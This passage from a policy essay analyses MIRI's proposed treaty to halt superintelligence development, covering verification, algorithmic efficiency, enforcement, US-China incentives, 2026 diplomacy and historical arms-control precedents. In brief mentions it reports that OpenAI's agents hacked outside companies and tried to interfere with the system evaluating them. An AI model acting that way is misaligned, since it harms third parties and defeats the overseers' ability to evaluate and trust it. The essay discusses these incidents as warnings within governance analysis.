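A new training method may exist only in a few people's heads, so inspectors would have to talk to researchers as well as count chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields and tell them what was forbidden. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs, because a run that used a method not on the approved list would probably mean that somebody had been doing restricted research.

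People who reported violations would get protection from dismissal and prosecution, and governments would offer them and their families asylum. Agreements binding them to silence would be void. MIRI also proposes that the coalition pay former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them. An international centre founded in 1994 set a precedent by keeping Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

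These measures could start without new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. A researcher who knew of a secret state project would be unlikely to mention it in front of that government. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

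### How better algorithms weaken the limits

The plan's main technical weakness is that better algorithms get more from the same computation. The threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. After five years at that rate, one operation would do as much as 243 do today. A legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, a similar gain, 216-fold, would take three years.

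The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At the slow end, the 243-fold improvement would take about nine years, and at the fast end a little over three. Their study covered language models from 2012 to 2023, so the estimates may not describe progress since then, let alone progress during a halt.

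Better algorithms would also make hidden chips more dangerous. A secret site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in a year. After three and a half years of threefold annual gains, the same number of operations would achieve as much as 7 × 10^26 do today, which is roughly what Astra took by Fithian's estimate. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limits, but they would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips, which are the hardest to find. MIRI wants to restrict research so that the limits can stay at a level inspectors can enforce. The draft also covers research into more efficient AI chips, because a site that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

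The strongest objection to these restrictions concerns freedom of speech, because the draft would make it illegal to teach or publish banned research as well as to carry it out. US courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to treat privately discovered ideas as secret from the moment they are conceived. They might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case. Knowledge of AI is also already widespread, with about 70,000 people attending the top conferences.

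It is also unclear how far a research ban could slow progress, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves that question to future work. Even an imperfect ban could help. If it cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the 243-fold improvement would take more than 13 years instead of five. But MIRI expects that the halt might have to last for decades, so the limits would still have to come down eventually.

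### Enforcement and the risk of nuclear war

If inspectors find a violation, the accused government has 36 hours under the draft to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council is not satisfied, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Members would normally refuse from the start to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could freeze its assets, refuse visas to its citizens and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the data centre.

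Scher and colleagues would limit the use of force. The attacker could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and would have to state publicly what would end the attack. But any member could decide for itself that the evidence justified a strike, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. The United States or China could presumably veto a ruling against itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, brought this idea to public attention in 2023, when he wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) says he was so blunt because he wanted a treaty that governments would enforce, and he expected critics to call him naive if he left enforcement out. He also thinks unclear warnings start wars. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly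 because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for a willingness to give way. Yudkowsky wants every government to know in advance what would provoke an attack, so that it can avoid one. He opposes violence by individuals, which he says would not stop AI and would harm the movement against it.

Many people find the proposal alarming because some of the countries that might defy a ban have nuclear weapons. If China threatened to bomb OpenAI's data centres unless the United States shut the company down within six months, Washington would probably suspect a bluff. It would refuse in any case, because giving in would invite more demands, and it might hide its data centres and speed up its work on AI. China would then have to back down or attack a nuclear power. A treaty among other countries doesn't solve this problem, because a nuclear power that never signed would see the same kind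 of threat. False reports of a hidden data centre could also start a war, just as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

Yudkowsky replies with the example of North Korea, which he says is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that this terrified the United States and China, and that they would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. They would use conventional missiles, because he sees no need for nuclear ones and wants to preserve the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for it. Even if it might, he does not think fear of its bombs is a reason to let it wreck an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

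Whether this is convincing depends on how likely the data centre is to cause human extinction. If extinction is nearly certain, almost any other risk is worth taking to prevent it. If the chance is one in a thousand, and a strike has a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war, the strike may well be the greater danger. Yudkowsky's example also favours his case, because in it North Korea is weak and the United States and China are on the same side. A strike by one of those two on the other would be far more dangerous.

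Scher and colleagues mention some ways to deal with a cheating rival that would suit the two great powers better than force. Each could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stopped working unless several governments regularly renewed their permission. Or both countries could keep their most important data centres in a third country. The draft includes none of these measures, and the first two would need hardware that a state could not tamper with.

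### Can a coalition stop countries that do not join?

Yudkowsky insists that a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world. MIRI argues that not every country would have to sign, because a coalition could stop the rest if it controlled the chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out. Outsiders could not buy new chips, and their old ones would wear out or become obsolete. They could not secretly train models on rented chips either, because inspectors would be watching the coalition's data centres.

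To attract members, the coalition would also let them use its computers for approved purposes and help poorer countries with the costs of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions, including bans on importing their AI services. Citizens of member states who moved abroad to do banned research would risk arrest.

Control of new chips is the strongest part of this argument. MIRI points out that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. Chips that outsiders already own are a greater worry. At the speed used above, a country with only 10,000 H100s could do 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year, or 160 times the draft's limit. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of chips joins. It expects most of them to give in to pressure to join, since they depend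 on trade with the United States, China or both.

MIRI concedes that outsiders could cause trouble in other ways. Even a handful of leading researchers who emigrated could greatly help a rogue project. Companies inside the coalition would object to competitors who could ignore its rules, and might lobby their governments to stay out of it. Outsiders could also keep improving their algorithms, though MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to make up for the coalition's advantage. That is plausible, because researchers need chips to test new methods, but the coalition would still have to keep watching such countries for as long as the halt lasted.

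The argument does not work if either the United States or China stays out. A coalition without the United States would lack the companies that design most AI chips and several of those that build the best models. If China stayed out, the coalition would be trying to withhold chips from a country that already has at least a million and is learning to make its own. The coalition also could not credibly threaten to bomb data centres in either country.

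## Would the United States and China sign?

A halt needs both the United States and China, and each would have to prefer stopping together to trying to win. A simple game with illustrative numbers shows what that preference depends on. Each country either halts or races. If only one races, it gets 100 points and the other gets 0. If both halt, each gets 60, and if both race, each gets 50. If either country races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves both with −1,000 instead.

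If China halts, the United States gets 60 by halting too. If it races instead, it gets 100 unless the catastrophe happens, so its average payoff is 100 − 1,100p. Halting is better once p exceeds 40/1,100, or about 3.6%. If China races, the United States faces the same risk of catastrophe whatever it does, but racing gets it 50 instead of 0 if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Racing is then better unless catastrophe is certain. The same holds for China.

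| Chance of catastrophe | Both halt | Race while the rival halts | Halt while the rival races | Both race | Confidence needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 89 | −10 | 39.5 | No amount is enough |
| 5% | 60 | 45 | −50 | −2.5 | 76% |
| 10% | 60 | −10 | −100 | −55 | 39% |
| 25% | 60 | −175 | −250 | −212.5 | 14% |

The last column shows the minimum probability a country must assign to its rival actually halting for halting to be its own better choice. In the 10% row, if q is the probability that the rival halts, halting is worth 60q − 100(1 − q) on average and racing is worth −10q − 55(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 45/115, or about 39%.

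A treaty is possible if both governments put the chance of catastrophe above 3.6%, because neither would then want to cheat if the other had stopped. But they can still race if each expects the other to. The treaty is stable only if each is confident enough that the other will stop, and the more dangerous they think the race is, the less confident they need to be.

However, both governments have to believe this. If Washington puts the risk at 10% and Beijing at 1%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, so Washington will race too. A bigger prize also raises the threshold, from 3.6% to about 29% if winning alone is worth 500 points instead of 100. The game also assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. A country with no rival close behind might have time to be careful, which would make racing alone more attractive than it is in the table.

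### What Washington has said

Trump puts a very high value on winning. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said at a press conference on 20 November (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI in general, including today's models. In late September he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

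He has also left some room for an agreement. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in the Shenzhen speech he called the technology almost entirely good but said it had some bad aspects and needed careful handling. He told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. At the November press conference, he again said the two countries could set up safeguards. He might not see a deal between two governments as "globalist", and MIRI's draft would start with only two members. But the draft's main purpose is to slow or stop AI development, which he has refused to do.

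Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the preparations for the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech of 10 November in which he said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences, but added that the need to manage new kinds of risk will grow as the technology advances. The administration might therefore agree to more later if its view of the danger changes.

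Trump might struggle to deliver a treaty even if he wanted one. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to keep his promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations with China to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets in January.

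### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials talk more about keeping AI under control, but they have not offered a halt either. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI remains under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A government could say this while training models as fast as it can, since American companies also say they want human control.

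Beijing's larger complaint is that the United States wants to stay ahead. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries meant rejecting zero-sum games and not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. Wang was speaking about relations in general, not AI, but in November Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, applied the complaint to AI. He thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

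China's attitude to nuclear talks suggests how it might react to a halt. In Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times, a state newspaper, called three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. A halt on AI would likewise leave China in second place, with weaker models and fewer advanced chips. It would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead, which China should welcome if it expects to lose the race. Its reaction would therefore depend largely on whether its leaders believe they can still win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

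### The September summit and its two accounts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments seventh out of eight.

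The American and Chinese accounts give the talks different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Xinhua called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

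The dispute over the name matters less than how little the two sides promised. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the Chinese text contains no limit on training, chips or research. McGuire thinks this may already be close to the most the relationship allows at present, although he sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

The incident channel could be useful if the two governments can agree on when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on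 serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would come too late to prevent the accident itself.

In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

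### Did the November talks take place?

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the summit. This may be why Xinhua called November's meeting the "next" exchange. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The two leaders discussed AI when they met on 19 November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. By 22 November there was no public report of a separate session between officials.

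What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen is also unclear. Bessent said afterwards that both wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, which noted that Washington had not yet published its own account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on safety management, but the longer reports from CNA and NDTV don't mention one. Even if the agreement on military AI holds, it covers how armies use AI, so the companies could keep making their models more capable.

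A dispute over chips had made the meeting harder. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Guo thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China has also reduced the chance of safety talks. She says officials in Beijing do not know who they can talk to because Trump's cabinet is openly divided over the restrictions.

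### The United Nations in September

The United Nations took up AI in the same week as the Washington summit. On 21 September its scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, in his farewell address to world leaders, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the same meeting.

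On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, which is far less than a halt. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted governments to act immediately. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt work on recursive self-improvement.

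Other governments could do much of what Aguirre wants without the United States or China, at least in their own markets. For example, they could refuse to admit a company's products until it met their safety rules. They could not use the Security Council to force either country to halt, because both have a veto. The week did show that many smaller countries were worried, which would matter if they tried to pressure the two large ones.

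### Would China win if America stopped?

A common objection to stopping AI is that China would win, and this is one reason Amodei opposes a halt. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip sales, and he has praised the incident channel as a step toward that coordination.

His point is a good reason for the United States not to halt alone, but a much weaker argument against a treaty that stops China too, because China could then get ahead only by cheating on a large scale. Amodei also thinks a halt is infeasible, and the official statements from both countries support him for now. But if the only obstacle is that China will not agree, the natural response is to find out what it would agree to, which an American government cannot do if it refuses to discuss a halt.

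Amodei also differs from those who want a treaty in believing that careful development can make the risk very small. He adds that well-built AI would help defend people against AI that others build carelessly. In the game above, p would then depend on who was racing. A careful American company might bring the chance of catastrophe below 3.6%, and winning would then be better than a joint halt. His argument therefore depends on whether anyone under competitive pressure can make superintelligence that safe before a less careful rival builds it. He has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

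MIRI's researchers think that nobody can control a superintelligence yet, so they care much less about who wins the race to build one. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, thinks whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that states could find this very attractive. But he questions whether it makes sense to talk about controlling one. If nobody could, neither the United States nor China would gain the advantage that both are racing for.

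The size of America's lead limits how long it could pause by itself. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. McGuire's judgement is similar, although he gives no figure. But if Fithian is right about China's shortage of hardware, China might catch up with American models during a pause and then take much longer to surpass them.

These are rough judgements, and the gap may have changed since 2025. If it is still about six months, a single pause of a few weeks would probably leave the United States ahead. But if each of the waits that Amodei wants the law to require after a new frontier model delayed American progress by a full 90 days, two of them would use up the lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because other research could continue during the wait. Even so, his milder plan would also eventually need China to slow down, which he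 accepts by including coordination with China.

Export controls help that coordination by slowing China down, which lets American companies spend more time on safety without falling behind. But they also make it harder, because they give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that talk of danger is another way to keep their country in second place. Trump concedes that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them, so the controls may slow China less in the long run than they do now.

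### Can a pact work without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments could agree on a treaty even though they do not trust each other. She expects a treaty built on shared values to fail because they disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired Israel's authority against money laundering, would start instead from their common interest in keeping control of systems that can copy themselves, escape oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

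Wagman would have the two sides agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs might be a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If they showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, certain kinds of development would have to slow or pause. She thinks this must happen before the ability appears, because afterwards may be too late.

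She doesn't expect perfect verification either. The aim is to detect cheating often enough, and punish it heavily enough, that each side does better by complying. In the game, at a 2% chance of catastrophe, a country gets 78 points by racing while its rival halts, against 60 for halting too. If cheating were always caught, a penalty of more than 18 points would remove the temptation. If inspectors caught only half of it, the penalty would have to exceed 36. A penalty could make a treaty work even between governments that don't fear AI enough to comply voluntarily. But both would first have to agree to the penalty, and it is hard to see who would enforce it against the United States or China.

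Her warning signs would also be hard to use. Some may have appeared already. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June, and Wagman notes that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If these count, the two governments would have to decide immediately whether to slow down, and each would want a definition that applied to the other's companies first. Foreign inspectors could detect a jump in computing power more easily than a model's attempt to manipulate a test, which a company might not disclose. A limit on the size of training runs is cruder than a list of warning signs, but the governments would have less to argue about when deciding whether it had been crossed.

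### What if the danger is overstated?

Governments that do not believe in the danger have a simpler reason to refuse. If Trump is right to dismiss it, or if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a "normal technology", a halt would give up medical and economic progress for very little added safety.

Supporters of a treaty can answer that avoiding even a small chance of extinction is worth a lot. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 points instead of 1,000, the threshold for preferring a joint halt falls from 3.6% to about 0.4%. But a large enough assumed loss could justify almost any restriction, so sceptics are right to ask for evidence that the chance is real. They may also think a joint halt is worth much less than 60 points. If it were worth 40, both countries would be better off racing together whenever the chance of catastrophe was below about 1%.

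Smaller accidents can change how likely people think extinction is, though no experiment can settle the question. Amodei and Wagman both treat the OpenAI incident as a warning. Trump had already seen it when he refused to slow AI development, so one accident of that size was not enough to persuade him.

### A standards body instead

Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks governments should set up an international standards body while a binding treaty is out of reach. The body would write safety rules for AI, certify the countries whose laws met them and name those whose laws did not. Its rules could, for example, require outside testing of models and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision, with the ability to stop it.

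His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses each country's laws and regulators, rather than sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks must take extra care with customers in blacklisted countries, and many stop doing business there because a mistake could bring a fine of billions of dollars. The task force has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

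An AI body could control trade in a similar way. Members could refuse to buy AI services from countries that regulate AI badly, or to sell them chips, cloud computing and advanced models. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory. Trager thinks that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did, and that governments could set up the body within months. They would not need to wait for the inspections that MIRI's draft requires, because anyone can read a country's laws. The body would use information from cloud providers and AI developers to check whether companies obeyed those laws.

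This is much easier to start than a treaty, and the G20 could do it with a paragraph like the one the G7 wrote in 1989. It would also give smaller countries a way to act together. But they would have to be willing to use their power against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Banks fear the task force's lists partly because they need access to the dollar, which the United States controls. No outside power has similar leverage over the United States. Taiwan makes most of America's advanced chips, but it is unlikely to withhold them from the country it relies on for protection against China. Threats to withhold chips would have less effect on China, which is already learning to do without American ones.

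The body Trager proposes could make frontier development more careful and help governments learn to work together. It could also respond quickly to new dangers, as the task force did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But it would not stop companies from building superintelligence under supervision, and its rules would depend on information from companies and governments that have reasons to hide their most dangerous work. For those who think nobody can build superintelligence safely, the body would be useful mainly if it led to stricter limits before the companies succeeded.

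## What do past treaties on dangerous technology show?

Supporters of a halt often point to earlier treaties when critics call it unrealistic. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the nuclear agreements, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He claims only that governments have done similar things before, not that stopping AI would be normal or easy. One counterexample is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused.

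### The Baruch Plan

In the speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run research reactors and some power plants under licence. Since only the authority could lawfully do the dangerous work, inspectors who saw anyone else doing it would know at once that it was a violation. MIRI's draft applies the same idea to large groups of chips outside monitored sites.

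The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only after the system was working. A country that broke the rules could not escape punishment by using its Security Council veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

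Each plan asked the other side to give up its advantage first. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources while the Americans kept their bombs (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, their uranium deposits and the secrecy of their research progress, and that Washington wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue negotiating. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

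Campaigners have drawn different lessons from this. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when that would be best for humanity. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

But a more modest plan would probably have failed too. The historian David Holloway notes in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) that in August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run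 the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

Inspections posed a deeper obstacle, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. The same problem could arise with AI, since MIRI's draft would have governments reveal their chip sites to rivals that might later attack them. After the Baruch Plan failed, some Americans wanted to impose it by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back partly because the public was tired of war and because the Soviet Union would probably have overrun much of Europe in response.

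In some ways the United States and China are better placed to make a deal than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier then if the two sides had been equally strong. Today both countries have advanced AI, although the United States has far more chips. MIRI's draft also gives both countries a veto, which Baruch refused to allow. His critics thought removing the veto was pointless, because if the agreement broke down the only real sanction would be war, and a veto couldn't prevent that.

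In 1946, however, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and governments rather than companies controlled the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution against reading too much into a single case, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. But they conclude that proposals that seem naive can become official policy in a crisis, which is encouraging for supporters of a halt. The United States proposed giving up its most powerful weapon only ten months after Hiroshima.

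### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, while every other member promises not to acquire any. In return, those members may use nuclear power, and the five have promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material into bombs. Many countries signed because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb, and because an alliance with a nuclear power already protected them.

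Supporters often measure the treaty's success against a forecast by President Kennedy. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (2021). The Council for a Livable World, an American arms-control group, uses a higher figure of 25. The actual number was six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. It was seven in 1975, after India's first test, and is nine today.

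This comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time, so he had reason to stress the danger. Three months later, and five years before countries began signing the NPT, a US intelligence estimate posted by the Wilson Center predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. Some countries gave up their nuclear weapons programs for reasons other than the treaty. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, told a symposium covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped once the Cold War ended.

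Countries have also cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or stayed out of it. Iraq had a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors who visited only the sites it declared missed most of it until after the 1991 Gulf War. This supports MIRI's insistence on looking for undeclared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, which shows how little other countries may do when a determined government leaves. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

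Cost is one point in favour of AI controls. More governments could probably have afforded a small bomb programme than can afford to train a model like Astra, and most of those that could have afforded a bomb never built one. A 1963 American estimate published by the National Security Archive put the cost of a programme making two bombs a year at no more than $180 million, or a little under $1 billion in more recent money. At the 2025 price MIRI quotes, 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3 billion. But as algorithms improve, more governments will be able to afford a model like Astra.

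MIRI itself thinks the NPT is a poor model for its plan. Its *The Coalition* (2025) points out that nonproliferation keeps a weapon out of the wrong hands, whereas a halt would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence. An equivalent of the NPT would let American and Chinese companies carry on while other countries promised not to compete. Smaller countries might object, and such a treaty would do nothing about the risk that a leading company loses control of its AI.

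Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also draw on the nuclear age, but they propose deterrence instead of a treaty. States would be discouraged from trying to dominate others through AI by the fear that rivals would sabotage the project. MIRI replies that some leaders and companies can't be deterred because they will think the prize is worth any risk. Nuclear deterrence also mainly discourages countries from using weapons they already have, whereas a government that wanted to stop superintelligence by sabotage would have to guess how close its rival was to building it. A wrong guess could start a war over a harmless project.

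### The American and Soviet arms agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their own arsenals in 1972, with the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). These froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. By then both countries could destroy each other, so more missiles cost more money without making either much safer. Each used satellites to count the other's launchers and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. ControlAI sees this as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate when they can check on each other without constant inspections.

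Satellite monitoring worked quite well for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the limits on missile defence, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. But an agreement on AI would need foreign inspectors inside data centres from the start, and the superpowers did not accept large-scale on-site inspections until 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their medium-range land-based missiles. They destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection.

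The early agreements also did not stop the arms race. The 1972 SALT freeze, which came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, allowed both sides to put more warheads on each missile, and the world's stock of warheads grew to about 70,000 by 1986. It has since fallen to around 12,000, helped by later treaties and the end of the Cold War. Public pressure, including the nuclear freeze movement, may also have helped. SALT is a better precedent for pacing an arms race than for halting one.

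The agreements were not permanent either. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and the medium-range missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking the latter. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Two of the agreements lasted about 30 years, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a halt to last for decades. But governments can still negotiate another arms treaty when one ends, whereas if MIRI is right about superintelligence, they might not get that chance after a halt ends.

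### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned developing, making and stockpiling germs or toxins as weapons since 1975, while allowing research on vaccines and other protection. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable on the battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries could make them cheaply, so a worldwide ban served American interests.

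The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

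This is a powerful example for opponents of an AI treaty, because a great power signed a ban and broke it on an enormous scale for at least 14 years before a senior insider told the West. Supporters can answer that the convention had no inspection system, whereas Scher and colleagues made verification central to their draft. A large data centre is also easier to notice than a germ laboratory because it uses far more electricity.

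That answer works better for the limits on chips than for the ban on research. Soviet scientists could pass off weapons research as work on medicines, and AI researchers could likewise claim to be improving a medical model. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. MIRI would rely heavily on whistleblowers to catch secret research, and the Soviet case suggests they may come forward very late.

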